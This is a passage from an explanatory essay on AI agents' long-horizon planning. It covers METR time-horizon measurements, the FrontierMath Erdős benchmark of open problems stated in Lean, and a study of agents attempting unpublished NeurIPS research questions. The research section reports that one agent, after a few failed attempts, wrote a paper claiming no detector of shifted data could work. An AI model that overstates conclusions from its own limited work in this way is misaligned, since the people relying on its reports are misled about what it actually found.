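Here *p(t)* is the chance of success on a task that an expert completes in time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is one hour and *β* is 1, the agent succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, but its 80% horizon is only 15 minutes. These two horizons are close to those METR first reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be 36 seconds. So an agent that can often complete hour-long tasks may be reliable only on much shorter ones.

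As with the Tower of Hanoi, a steady rate of mistakes could explain much of this gap. An agent that made mistakes at a steady rate and succeeded half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes. But this doesn't explain all of METR's results. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of similar length therefore differed greatly in difficulty for GPT-5. It may have had no stored method for the tasks it always failed, and been unable to devise one.

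When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR needs many tasks long enough that the agent often fails. Without them, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. METR can therefore tell that a model has a very long horizon, but can't reliably rank models with horizons above 16 hours.

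*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes is a form of replanning, but it may not require a long or original plan. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which every fix reveals a new problem. A programmer can't plan all of that in advance, but one who knows many debugging methods can choose the next step as each problem appears.

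The tasks also have clearly stated goals and results that a program can check. An agent could therefore complete much of the work by carefully applying a broad store of known methods. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when they are assessed on the overall quality of their work rather than on automatic tests alone. A task's length alone is a poor guide to how much new planning it requires.

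### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Open mathematical problems offer a stronger guarantee of novelty, because no model can have memorised a solution that nobody has found. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, chose the most interesting and difficult of 652 open ones. He included only problems whose solution would deserve publication in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

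The research organisation Epoch AI runs the benchmark and states each conjecture in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step of a proof. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems under these conditions in the first evaluation, and Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems.

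Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Solutions found outside the benchmark didn't have to meet its limits on money and time, so this count can't be compared directly with September's low score. But the solutions do show that the score was not a lasting limit on what AI systems could solve.

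These tasks provide both the rules and the goal. Lean defines the legal steps and the conjecture is the goal, much as in the proofs that the Logic Theorist found in 1956. Nobody knows which of an enormous number of possible arguments leads to a proof, so a system has to find a new sequence of steps, and remembering a finished solution is not enough.

The steps may still be familiar. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution that relied on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to that problem before. Combining known techniques in a new way requires both knowledge and a way to find the right combination. A proof alone doesn't show whether the system found that combination with a general planner or with a good sense, learned from many other proofs, of what to try. Failure isn't good evidence that a model can't plan either, since expert mathematicians had also failed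 to solve these problems.

### Research without a fixed test of success

In much scientific research, no program can check whether the work has succeeded. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer matches the data it was built for. Because neither paper was public, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

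The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for running the model, additional computing for experiments, and internet access. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty computing set-ups. They did all the engineering without human help, except that the researchers had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

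The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too quickly. In the study of changing data, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach. It wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

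A search backtracks when it abandons a failing option and returns to another. The agents did this on a small scale by rerunning experiments and changing details, but they didn't start the project again from a different idea, even though each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent. They had another copy of the model review their papers. In dozens of rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. The agents usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims.

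The engineering took long sequences of actions, but most of it was everyday programming, and a broad store of methods suits that kind of work. The agents' first hypotheses may also have come from stored knowledge of the field. The agents failed when the obvious ideas didn't work and they needed a new plan. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause. Their suggestions include a lack of creativity and fixating on an early conclusion. The agents also had to judge what would make a worthwhile paper, so poor planning may not have been the only problem.

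Another test, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar results, though this agent ran out of money in just over two days. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They had not tested Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which both did far better than earlier models at working out the rules of unfamiliar games.
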